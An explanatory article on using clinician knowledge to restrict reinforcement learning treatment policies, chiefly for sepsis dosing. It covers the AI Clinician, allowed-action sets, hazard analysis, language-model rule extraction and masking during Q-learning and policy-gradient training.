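# Using clinician knowledge to restrict the actions of reinforcement learning policies in healthcare

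## What does it mean to restrict a treatment policy's actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that computes rules for making a series of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next and the result may appear only at the end. Doctors make decisions like this in intensive care. A doctor adjusts a drug, the patient's condition changes, and the doctor adjusts the drug again, but the patient's survival or death may come weeks later. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019 that applied reinforcement learning to intensive care, 16 of them to drug dosing.

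A treatment policy computed from hospital records can recommend a dose that no clinician would give. One remedy is to use clinical knowledge to specify in advance which treatments the policy may choose for each kind of patient. Sepsis treatment shows why a policy may need this restriction and how the restriction changes it.

### Sepsis as a problem with 25 actions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that develops when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional practice as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it brings no further improvement, and starting vasopressors if the shock persists. Clinicians still disagree about using a single target and about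 how to balance the two treatments. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) frame this as a reinforcement learning problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Time is divided into four-hour steps, and the decision at each step is how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give. Each treatment has five levels: none, and four that split the non-zero doses in the records into quarters. The 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels are the possible *actions*, which together form the *action space*. The problem does not include antibiotics or anything else the patient receives.

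The *state*, s, summarizes the patient at one step, including age, vital signs, laboratory results, and treatment so far. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. In the sepsis problem, it is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. A *policy*, π, gives the action to choose in each state, or a probability for each of the 25 actions.

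To compare actions, the algorithm needs a figure for how good each one is in the long run. That figure is the *Q-value*, the expected total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen to the patient, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and γ is 0.99. If an action leads to an 80% chance of survival, and the outcome arrives ten steps later, its Q-value is 0.99¹⁰ × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), or about 54.

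The best possible policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the standard equation for its Q-values:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over the states s′ that might come next, P is the probability of reaching each one, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The value of a dose now therefore depends on the highest value in the next state's row of the table, so an error in that row can make the current dose's value wrong too.

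Researchers can't let an algorithm experiment with doses on septic patients the way a game-playing program experiments with moves, so they use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the algorithm learns only from recorded decisions and outcomes. The pattern of decisions that produced the records, here the clinicians', is called the *behaviour policy*. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) identifies the lack of exploration as the key difference from learning in a simulator. Medical records cover only some of the possible pairs of state and action, and they reflect a different policy than the one researchers want to assess.

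### The AI Clinician

The best-known reinforcement learning policy for treating sepsis is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Most later work on restricted sepsis policies responds to it in some way.

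The team took 48 variables for each patient at each four-hour step and grouped similar patient-steps into 750 clusters, each of which became a state. They used 80% of the data for training, counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, and turned the counts into probabilities. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. An algorithm then started from a random policy, computed its values, improved it, and repeated the last two steps until nothing changed. The team did all this 500 times with different clusterings, kept the model that looked best on held-out data, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals.

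The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's recommendations. When the clinicians' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in three cases out of four.

This pattern may have a clinical rationale. Some clinical research suggests that an early low dose of vasopressor may spare the patient excess fluid, and the 2018 paper presents its result as support for that strategy. The policy also scored well in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past treatment to estimate how a policy would have done. Its median score was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to 100. But these scores are estimates, and no patient received treatment under the policy. Mortality was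 lowest where the doses given matched the recommended ones, but differences between the patients could also produce that association. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' reply to critics, called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

Other models also preferred vasopressors. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* uses the same grid of 25 actions. Clinicians in its data avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time and gave neither treatment about 25% of the time. Every learned policy withheld both treatments less often than the clinicians did. In *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, a neural network trained without clinical guidance also chose higher vasopressor doses than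 the clinicians did.

### Why the learned policy drifts towards rare treatments

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for patients to whom it would have given far more treatment than their doctors did. One was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery, who went home in good condition. By twenty hours into her stay, her doctors had cut back or stopped both fluids and vasopressors. For patients in her state, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

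The counts in the training data explain much of the policy's recommendation. The state occurred 632 times. Clinicians took the common action 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. They used the recommended aggressive treatment six times, and all six patients survived. An algorithm that compares average survival selects the aggressive treatment because its survival rate is 100%, against 92% for the common action.

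Six patients are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose the larger doses made no difference and every patient in this state had a 92% chance of survival. All six would still survive about 60% of the time. If three actions in the same state had each been tried on six patients, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be about 94%. The common action, given to 161 patients, would almost never have one. An algorithm that picks the highest of 25 noisy averages is therefore biased towards the noisiest ones. The AI Clinician excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but this would not remove one that occurred six times.

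The policy also recommended rarely used treatments for other patients. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended action least often. In these states, which made up 26% of the transitions in the training data, the recommended action had an average of 6.4 observations per state, while the most common action had 154.5. Clinicians most commonly gave no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the learned policy recommended vasopressors in 87 of the 100 and large doses in 49. The 2019 reply to critics reports that clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is a fair point about most states, but in the other 237 clinicians had taken the recommended action 5% of the time or less.

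Ji and colleagues say only that the high doses "may be linked" to small samples, which are probably not the whole explanation. The replicated model also simulated patients leaving intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would not normally allow. A vasopressor was running in the last step of 53% of the simulated discharges that ended in survival, compared with 5% in the training records. Coarse four-hour steps and records cut off after 20 steps could both contribute to this difference.

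The problem gets worse when a neural network replaces the table of counts, because the network produces a Q-value for every action, including those that never occur in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Even if the errors have no upward bias, taking the maximum over actions introduces one, and the equation for Q* then passes the inflated value back to every state that leads to the one where it arose. A learner that can act tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate, but an offline learner never collects that result.

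Their experiments used a simulated hopping robot. In one, two copies of the same algorithm learned from identical data, but only one copy chose the movements that generated it. The other copy did markedly worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came entirely from an expert policy, and the algorithm still moved away from the expert's actions and failed to learn. The same mechanism applies to sepsis, but the size of the effect does not carry over, because the robot's movements are continuous and a sepsis policy chooses among 25 dose combinations.

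For very sick patients, policies can drift in the opposite direction. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records received aggressive treatment, and many died because they were so ill. The records included no comparable patients who went untreated, so the data could not show that withholding treatment is worse. The policies therefore favored minimal treatment, which was rarely recorded for these patients, over treatments that were often followed by death.

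### The allowed-action set

A clinician who reads the bypass patient's chart does not need 632 similar cases to reject 848 mL of fluid. A restriction puts that judgement into the problem before the algorithm compares any values. Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function C that maps each state to a set of allowable actions. C(s) is then the *allowed-action set* for state s. A policy satisfies the restriction if it gives a positive probability only to actions in that set, in every state:

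Π_C = { π : π(a | s) > 0 only if a ∈ C(s), for all s and a }

Π_C is the set of all policies that satisfy C. If C(s) contains all 25 actions in every state, Π_C contains every policy. If one restriction allows only actions that another also allows, its set of policies is a subset of the other's. A *hard restriction* gives every action outside C(s) a probability of zero, so learning under one means searching for the best policy within Π_C.

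The bypass patient's vital signs were mostly normal, and about 12 hours into her stay the radiology notes had recorded signs of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Suppose a clinical team writes two rules for patients like her. The first is to give no vasopressors if blood pressure is on target without them. The second is to give no more than 50 mL of fluid in four hours if the lungs show oedema. The table below applies these rules to the 25 actions defined by the AI Clinician's dose levels. Each cell gives the rule that removes the action, and vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

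| Fluid over 4 hours | No vasopressor | 0.001–0.08 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.22–0.45 | Over 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **Allowed** | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure |
| 1–50 mL | **Allowed** | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure |
| 50–180 mL | Oedema | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| 180–530 mL | Oedema | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Over 530 mL | Oedema | Both | Both | Both | Both |

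Two actions remain, including the clinicians' usual 30 mL without a vasopressor. Both rules exclude the learned policy's recommendation, which is in the bottom row, third dose column. The flattering average from six patients no longer affects the choice, because it doesn't belong to either of the two actions the algorithm now compares.

C(s) can only use information contained in s. The AI Clinician's states came from demographics, vital signs, laboratory values and treatment data, but the oedema was recorded in the radiology notes, so a team that wanted the second rule would have to add oedema to the state. The restriction also doesn't change the accuracy of the value estimates for the actions inside C(s). If the algorithm knew every Q-value exactly and the reward captured everything that matters, the best policy in Π_C could at most equal the best unrestricted one. A restriction can therefore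 help only if the estimated values contain errors or the reward leaves out something that matters.

### A limit, a budget and a penalty

Papers use "constraint" for several methods that work quite differently in patient care. An allowed-action set limits individual actions for each patient at each step, and anyone can check a recommendation against it without predicting an outcome.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, a framework that Mu and colleagues trace to Altman (1999) and distinguish from their own, works with costs and budgets. Each action in each state carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the algorithm maximises expected reward subject to a ceiling d on expected total cost:

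maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

Suppose each four-hour step at the highest vasopressor level has a cost of 1, and the budget is 2. A policy that keeps one patient in ten at the highest level for 20 steps, and never uses that level for the other nine, has an average cost of 2 per patient and meets the constraint. The budget limits the total cost over time, averaged over patients, so no single dose violates it. This suits harms that build up, where one high dose may be acceptable but a long run of them is not. However, the algorithm must estimate future costs from the same limited records that made the Q-values unreliable.

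A cost budget can enforce an allowed-action set C(s). If every action outside C(s) has a cost of 1, every other action has a cost of 0, and the budget is zero, then a policy can meet the budget only by never taking a forbidden action in any state it reaches. An allowed-action set can also cap a patient's total exposure if the state records the exposure so far. For example, C(s) can exclude the highest dose once a patient has had 12 hours of it. This cap applies to each patient separately.

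A penalty in the reward is a form of *soft guidance*, which discourages an action without forbidding it. The algorithm subtracts λ from the reward whenever the policy chooses an action outside C(s), but a large enough estimated gain can outweigh the penalty. In the bypass patient's state, ignoring discounting, the average reward was 100 for the aggressive treatment and about 84 for the usual one. The aggressive treatment would therefore still rank higher with a penalty of 10, but not with a penalty of 20. Because the gap of 16 may only reflect chance outcomes in six patients, setting λ means guessing the size of an unknown estimation error.

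A penalty can also discourage the wrong behavior. Riachi and colleagues discuss a sepsis policy whose reward was meant to discourage organ failure by deducting points for a high organ-failure score and for any rise in it. The sickest patients had high scores and received aggressive treatment, so aggressive treatment was associated with deductions in the records whether or not it helped. As a result, the learned policy recommended less of it for those patients.

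## How does clinical knowledge become a set of allowed actions?

A program can't apply the two rules for the bypass patient as written. Someone has to decide which recorded number stands for "on target", how recent it must be, and what happens if nobody measured it. *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues, 2024) defines the required result as a set A(s) of feasible actions for each state s, on which the policy must place all of its probability. This is the same as the allowed-action set C(s). The definition also requires every set to contain at least one action. Several sensible rules can together violate this requirement by removing all 25 sepsis doses for some patient.

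### Where the rules come from

Clinical guidelines are the obvious source of allowed actions, and researchers have been turning them into software since at least the 1990s. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) traces this work back to Arden Syntax and PROforma, two early frameworks for running clinical decision rules on structured data.

However, guidelines mostly cover what to offer, so much of their content doesn't establish which actions to exclude from C(s). A blood pressure target of 65 mmHg doesn't determine which of the 25 combinations would be unacceptable at 58 mmHg, and a recommendation to offer one scan doesn't forbid another. To get a restriction, a team has to ask clinicians what they would refuse to give a particular patient, a question that a panel of experts can answer directly.

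Another source is hazard analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a process could hurt someone. It can reveal rules that clinicians follow but haven't thought to write down. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) used it in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* to identify the danger of a sudden change in vasopressor dose.

### One rule, from sentence to set

The clinical rule is not to make sudden large changes in the vasopressor dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a dose change acts quickly. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

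Each term now needs a recorded variable or a number. The dose is measured in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and a "sudden" change is one that happens from one step to the next. Jia and colleagues defined a "large" change as more than 0.75. They note that clinicians usually consider doses over 0.5 high and rarely use doses over 1.0.

Their model has the usual five vasopressor levels, with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. If v is the last dose the patient received and d(a) is the median dose for action a, the rule becomes:

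C(s) = { a : |d(a) − v| ≤ 0.75 }

This set can be worked out from Jia and colleagues' dose levels, although they did not build it themselves. Removing a vasopressor level eliminates five of the 25 actions, one for each fluid level.

| Last dose, v | Vasopressor levels removed | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.036, including zero | Highest | 20 |
| 0.036 to 0.75 | No level removed | 25 |
| Above 0.75, up to 0.79 | Zero | 20 |
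| Above 0.79, up to 0.885 | Zero and the lowest non-zero level | 15 |
| Above 0.885, up to 1.005 | Zero and the two lowest non-zero levels | 10 |

The table shows problems that are hard to see in the sentence. A patient on 0.04 can go straight to 0.786, almost twenty times as much, because the difference of 0.746 is within the 0.75 limit. The highest level also covers every dose from 0.45 to 1.005, so a doctor who follows an allowed recommendation might still raise the dose by more than 0.75. And a patient on 0.9 who develops a dangerous heart rhythm can't be taken off the drug in one step.

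Missing data can reverse the rule's effect. Suppose a patient is on 0.9, but the last dose is missing from the record and the program reads the gap as zero. The first row of the table then applies, so the rule forbids continuing the current dose and permits stopping it at once. The program could instead carry the last known dose forward for a limited time, or estimate the value from similar patients. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) used estimates from similar patients to fill in missing values in its sepsis data. The program can also make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

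Assuming the worst when data are missing can also be unsafe. If every patient without a chest X-ray counts as having fluid in the lungs, the oedema rule prevents the policy from giving IV fluids to patients in shock who need them.

Clinicians should then review the rule on past patients, starting with cases where doctors broke it. Among the 2,160 patients in Jia and colleagues' test data, 60 had at least one recorded change above 0.75. Each could be an emergency that the rule should permit, a recording error or poor care, and reviewers have to read the chart to find out which. They also need to see changes that the rule allowed, such as the jump from 0.04 to 0.786, because a list of violations would leave them out.

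### Kinds of rule

The *choice of actions* is the easiest restriction to overlook, because it applies to every patient and nobody writes it down as a rule. The sepsis policies can't recommend an antibiotic because the action space doesn't contain one. Dose levels also restrict the policy. If the top level covers doses from 0.45 to 1.005, the policy can't choose 0.5 over 1.0, and a team that wants a ceiling of 0.75 has to split that level first.

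An *absolute dose limit* removes all doses above a set ceiling. Fang and colleagues cite clinical research in which typical vasopressor doses were 0.1 to 0.2 and doses above 0.75 were associated with higher mortality, though severity of illness could explain that association. A hard cap at 0.75 would have excluded 2.27% of the physicians' doses in their data. They object to simple caps because patients differ in what they can tolerate.

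A *contraindication* removes a treatment because of something about the patient, such as oedema or a recorded allergy. A rule can also forbid a combination of treatments. In *ALPACA* (2026), a simulated environment for Alzheimer's treatment, the policy may select any set of medication classes except one that combines "No Medication" with a drug. The simulator does not remove invalid combinations, but it penalizes them by ending the episode with a reward of −10.

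A *prerequisite* keeps a treatment or test out of C(s) until something else has happened. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) turns an example into code. It comes from the pancreatic cancer guideline published by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines for England and Wales. For patients with pancreatic abnormalities on imaging but no jaundice, doctors first offer a specialized CT scan, then a PET/CT scan or an endoscopic ultrasound with tissue sampling if the diagnosis is still unclear. As a restriction, this rule would allow the later tests into C(s) only once s records the CT scan and its unclear result.

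A *limit on change*, such as the 0.75 rule, restricts how far the new dose can be from the last one. Two patients with identical vital signs may therefore have different allowed doses if their last doses differed, so the state has to include the previous dose. Researchers have also applied one-step limits to ventilator settings.

### From a sepsis workflow to a changed model

Jia and colleagues began with the hospital workflow in which doctors would use the policy. A doctor recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor, sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drugs. The doctor goes first so that a later trial can measure how much the policy changes doctors' decisions, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

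Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then looked for hazards. They used SHARD, a method descended from safety studies of chemical plants, which applies the words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect" to each flow of information through a system. For vasopressors they listed six hazards:

- the patient gets no vasopressor
- the patient gets one unnecessarily
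- the patient gets the wrong vasopressor
- a single dose is wrong
- the dose changes suddenly between two steps
- the drug arrives late

The hazard analysis left out "early" because clinical research has not settled whether earlier vasopressors help. That unsettled question covers part of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors, so a hazard analysis of this kind would not rule that preference out.

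The team traced each hazard back through the workflow and found 19 possible causes for the sudden change in dose. Some do not involve the policy, such as a kinked line, a failed pump or a nurse's calculation error. In another, the policy recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it. Five causes lie in the model's design and development: an inadequate state, a coarse reward, a poor cost function (the quantity that training minimizes), poorly chosen training settings and unsuitable data.

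From these they derived six requirements. The main one, R0, requires sudden changes in the recommended dose to be "close to clinician practice". The other five address the five model-related causes. For example, R1 requires a state with enough information to control sudden changes, and R3 requires a cost function that penalizes hazardous behavior.

They next trained an existing sepsis model on records from the MIMIC-III intensive care database and tested it against R0. For each test patient, they found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive steps. The original policy made changes above 0.75 for more than a third of the patients, so the team returned to the design. They added the change from the previous dose to the state, dropped the time step from it, and added a term to the cost function:

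λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

V_change is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.75 or less and only 0.036λ₂ for a jump from zero to 0.786, so its effect depends heavily on λ₂.

| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of the 2,160 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
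| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The modification reduced the number of patients with a large change by 77.5%. Jia and colleagues consider R0 satisfied, although the modified policy still made large changes for nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did. R0 has no numerical threshold, so whether 8% is "close" to 3% is a matter of judgement. Counting dose changes on retrospective records also doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

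The penalty discourages large dose changes but does not rule them out, so some remain. Because the state includes the previous dose, the team could instead have prohibited any recommendation more than 0.75 away from the last dose given. That restriction would not address the kinked line or the failed pump. Jia and colleagues' safety case, a structured argument that the whole process is acceptably safe, therefore also includes controls outside the model, such as pump alarms and nurses who check with the doctor when they have a concern.

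A policy can also satisfy one safety requirement by creating another hazard. Fang and colleagues trained a sepsis policy with a hand-designed cost function to prevent excessive doses and sudden dose changes. The policy avoided both, but it never recommended any vasopressor. It would pass any test for sudden changes while producing the first hazard on Jia and colleagues' list, a patient who gets no vasopressor. A team therefore needs to check every rule against the full list of hazards.

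### When a safe action can't be carried out

An action can be clinically acceptable and still never happen, because the doctor ignores the recommendation or the clinic has no appointments. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose to put this into the action set for chronic diseases such as hypertension and type 2 diabetes. The authors work at Altitude, a company, and base the proposal on a quantity they call execution intensity:

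ε = ε_cap × ε_will

Willingness, ε_will, is the probability that a clinician starts the action if the service can deliver it. Capacity, ε_cap, is the probability that the service delivers the action once the clinician has decided on it. The system would estimate both from records of clinicians accepting or overriding its recommendations. An action is available in state s if its estimated ε reaches a threshold set for that action:

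A_avail(s) = { a : ε̂(s, a) ≥ ε_min(a) }

Suppose a clinician would request a same-day specialist referral 40% of the time (willingness), and the service could arrange it in 10% of those cases (capacity). Multiplying the two gives the referral an ε of 0.04. Singh and colleagues suggest that an action with less than a 5% chance of completion in the useful time window is effectively unavailable, so the referral is removed from the allowed actions. An automated phone call with a willingness of 0.8 and a capacity of 0.9 has an ε of 0.72, so it remains allowed.

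Unlike a clinical restriction, this set excludes actions because they probably won't happen. The excluded referral may still be the best option for the patient, and it may return to the set if the clinic hires another specialist. A system would need both this set and the clinically allowed set, and could choose only actions that appear in both. Singh and colleagues also keep some rules outside the policy, including patient consent and limits on how often the service may contact someone. Software checks these rules before any action goes ahead, and high-risk decisions go to a clinician.

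Filtering by willingness could entrench poor care. If doctors are slow to intensify treatment, their reluctance lowers ε for the stronger drug, and the policy may stop recommending it. The system would then collect little new evidence on whether those doctors would accept it. Singh and colleagues recognize a related fairness problem, that patients without transport or stable housing may have fewer available actions, and they let each organization decide whether to correct for this.

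Singh and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated patients. They trained one policy on data with ε fixed at 0.5. They trained a second on a mix of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and included ε in its state. They then tested both at four values of ε. At 0.5, the second policy lowered systolic blood pressure by an average of 13.9 mmHg, against 11.3 for the first. They conclude that only the second policy adapts when execution improves. The diabetes results fit this conclusion, but the blood pressure results don't. As ε rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the average reduction in blood pressure grew by 0.4 mmHg under the second policy and 0.5 under the first.

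The experiment also did not test the action filter, because the algorithm in the paper's appendix takes the maximum over all actions, not only the available ones. So the simulation offers some evidence for including ε in the state, but none for removing actions whose ε is low.

### Can language models write the rules?

Writing rules by hand is slow, and several teams have tried to automate it. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a language model extracts each recommendation from a guideline, including the patients it covers, the condition, the action and any exceptions. The pipeline discards recommendations that don't describe a concrete action or don't fit the form "if this condition, then this action". It turns the rest into decision trees and then into Python functions. Automatic checks confirm that each function has valid syntax, runs on sample inputs and matches its tree. A function could still pass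 all of these checks if the model made a mistake when turning the guideline into a tree.

Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to convert NICE guidelines into 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. The model first extracted the medical terms, then defined the relations between them, and finally wrote the rules in a logic language. One rule is to consider an urgent CT scan for a patient aged 60 or over who has weight loss and at least one of seven other symptoms. Three clinicians independently compared each rule, shown alongside a plain-English version, with the original guideline sentence.

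They judged most of the translations correct, and invented content was rare. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". They also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists and compared the output with recommendations that clinicians had validated. The F1 score was 82.5%. This score combines the share of generated recommendations that were correct with the share of correct recommendations that the system generated. The test was favorable because the examples in the model's prompts also came from the pancreatic guideline. The lung cancer rules, which had no examples of their own, were less accurate.

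Missing details matter more when a rule removes actions. Suppose the rule is "no more than 50 mL of fluid if the lungs show oedema, unless the patient is in shock". If the model drops the exception, patients with both oedema and shock can't get the fluid they need, and if it drops the condition, the limit applies to every patient not in shock, even those without oedema. The logic language can also introduce errors. It treats "not jaundice" as true whenever the record doesn't establish jaundice, so a patient nobody examined for jaundice counts as not having it.

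Gupta and colleagues used their rules to make recommendations, not to restrict a learned policy. Fang and colleagues came closer to restricting one when they tested cost functions designed by a language model in four algorithms for learning sepsis policies under constraints. These cost functions guide the policy but don't strictly limit its actions. To score a policy, they took equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died, picked the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's, and calculated the percentage of that half who had survived. If closeness to the policy had no relation to survival, the score would be about 50%.

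On combined fluid and vasopressor doses, the language model's costs raised the score for two of the algorithms, from 49.4% to 57.9% and from 51.3% to 54.4%. They lowered it for the other two, from 58.9% to 56.4% and from 51.0% to 50.7%. Differences between the patients could explain even the increases, as with the AI Clinician's mortality comparison.

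## How does an algorithm learn when some actions are forbidden?

Once a team has turned its rules into C(s), the easiest option is to apply C(s) only to the policy's final choice of action, but this can produce a worse policy than applying it during learning as well.

### Filtering the final choice

A filter leaves the learning algorithm as it was. The algorithm computes Q-values for all 25 sepsis actions, and the policy takes the highest-valued action that C(s) allows:

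π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), over a in C(s)

```
learn Q from the records, using all actions
for each new patient state s:
    if C(s) is empty: make no recommendation and alert the doctor
    otherwise: recommend the action in C(s) with the highest Q(s, a)
```

Forbidden actions can be blocked after training, when the policy chooses an action. This works with a policy that someone else has trained, and a hospital can change a rule without retraining. But the Q-values were still learned as if every action would be available later.

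An invented example has two decisions and no discounting (γ = 1). In the starting state s0, action A leads to s1 and action B leads to s2, both with zero reward. In s1, the forbidden action X gives a reward of 10 and the allowed action Y gives 2. In s2, the only action, Z, gives 5.

Ordinary learning gives A a value of 10, because X can follow it. A is allowed, so the policy picks it. In s1 the filter removes X, so the policy must take Y, for a total of 2. Starting with B would have earned 5.

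| | Filter after learning | Mask during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A in s0 | 10 | 2 |
| Value of B in s0 | 5 | 5 |
| Actions taken | A, then Y | B, then Z |
| Total reward | 2 | 5 |

If the filter is added only after training, the policy still chooses actions as if forbidden treatments will be available later. In sepsis, it might withhold vasopressors now because a very large dose later looks effective in the records, even though a rule forbids that dose.

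The bypass patient shows how a small sample can distort earlier decisions when the filter acts only on the final choice. When the algorithm evaluates earlier states that can lead to hers, it still values her state at 100. That is the average for six patients who received the aggressive treatment, which her rules exclude. The usual treatment was worth about 84, so the earlier decisions rely on a value that is too high, even though the policy never recommends the aggressive treatment for her.

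### Masking the learning target

The remedy is to apply C(s) inside the learning step. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating Q-values, takes one recorded step at a time, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It computes a target and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards it. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, restrict the maximum in that target to the actions allowed in the next state:

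target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over a′ in C(s′)

```
repeat over the recorded steps (s, a, r, s′):
    if s′ ends the stay: target = r
    otherwise: target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) with a′ in C(s′)
    move Q(s, a) part of the way towards target
for each new patient state s:
    recommend the action in C(s) with the highest Q(s, a)
```

In the invented example, the maximum in s1 now covers only Y, so A gets a value of 2 and the policy chooses B. The last two lines are the same filter as before, and they are still needed. The mask keeps the value of X out of the target for A, but nothing lowers the value of X itself, so a policy that chose from all the actions in s1 would still pick X.

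Kalweit and colleagues prove with a similar example that filtering actions only after learning can miss the best policy that obeys the rules. In their example, the unrestricted policy earns a reward of 3 by an unsafe route, the filtered one earns 1 and the masked one earns 2. They applied masking to lane changing on motorways. In one experiment, the algorithm learned from 147 hours of recorded German traffic, so the method does not require the algorithm to try actions for itself.

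Mu and colleagues use the same masked maximum in an algorithm that compares several candidate restrictions. They update the learner for each restriction only with steps whose actions satisfy that restriction. For the sepsis records, this would mean leaving out every step where a clinician broke the rule. If the Q-values are stored in a table, leaving out these steps doesn't affect the learned policy, because the algorithm never uses a forbidden action's value to choose an action or compute a target. If a neural network computes the Q-values, leaving them out could change its estimates for allowed actions, because the same weights produce the values of both allowed and forbidden actions.

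Masking the target also limits the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues described, because an inflated value for a forbidden action can no longer spread to earlier states. Inflated values can still spread from allowed actions that clinicians rarely took.

A learner that acts in a simulator can also avoid the mistake in the invented example by keeping the filter on throughout training. Whenever the learner proposes X, the filter replaces it with Y and credits the proposal with the reward of 2, so the learner finds that s1 is worth only 2. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared methods of this kind on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor drone. Replacing unsafe actions during training performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

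Offline learning can't rely on a filter to replace forbidden actions during training, because the hospital records show what happened when clinicians made the decisions without one. The mask therefore has to be applied to the learning target. Researchers working on ventilator settings have applied it to both the target and the final choice of action.

### Masking a policy's probabilities

Some algorithms adjust the probability of each action directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. They are called policy gradient methods, because they change the policy in the direction, or gradient, that increases its expected reward. A mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and divides the others by their total, so that they add up to 1 again:

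π_C(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), for a in C(s), with the sum over b in C(s)

π_C(a | s) = 0, for every other action

Suppose the network gives a forbidden dose a probability of 0.90 and two allowed doses probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04. Masking removes the forbidden dose and rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40. If the team added the mask only after training, this preference comes from a small difference between two doses that the policy was unlikely to choose. If the team had applied the mask from the start, the algorithm would have had to compare the two allowed doses properly during training.

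In practice, the network produces a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe the usual method, which replaces the score of every forbidden action with a very large negative number:

```
scores = network(s)
for each action a not in C(s): scores[a] = −100,000,000
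probabilities = softmax(scores)
draw an action from probabilities
in training, compute the update from these same probabilities
```

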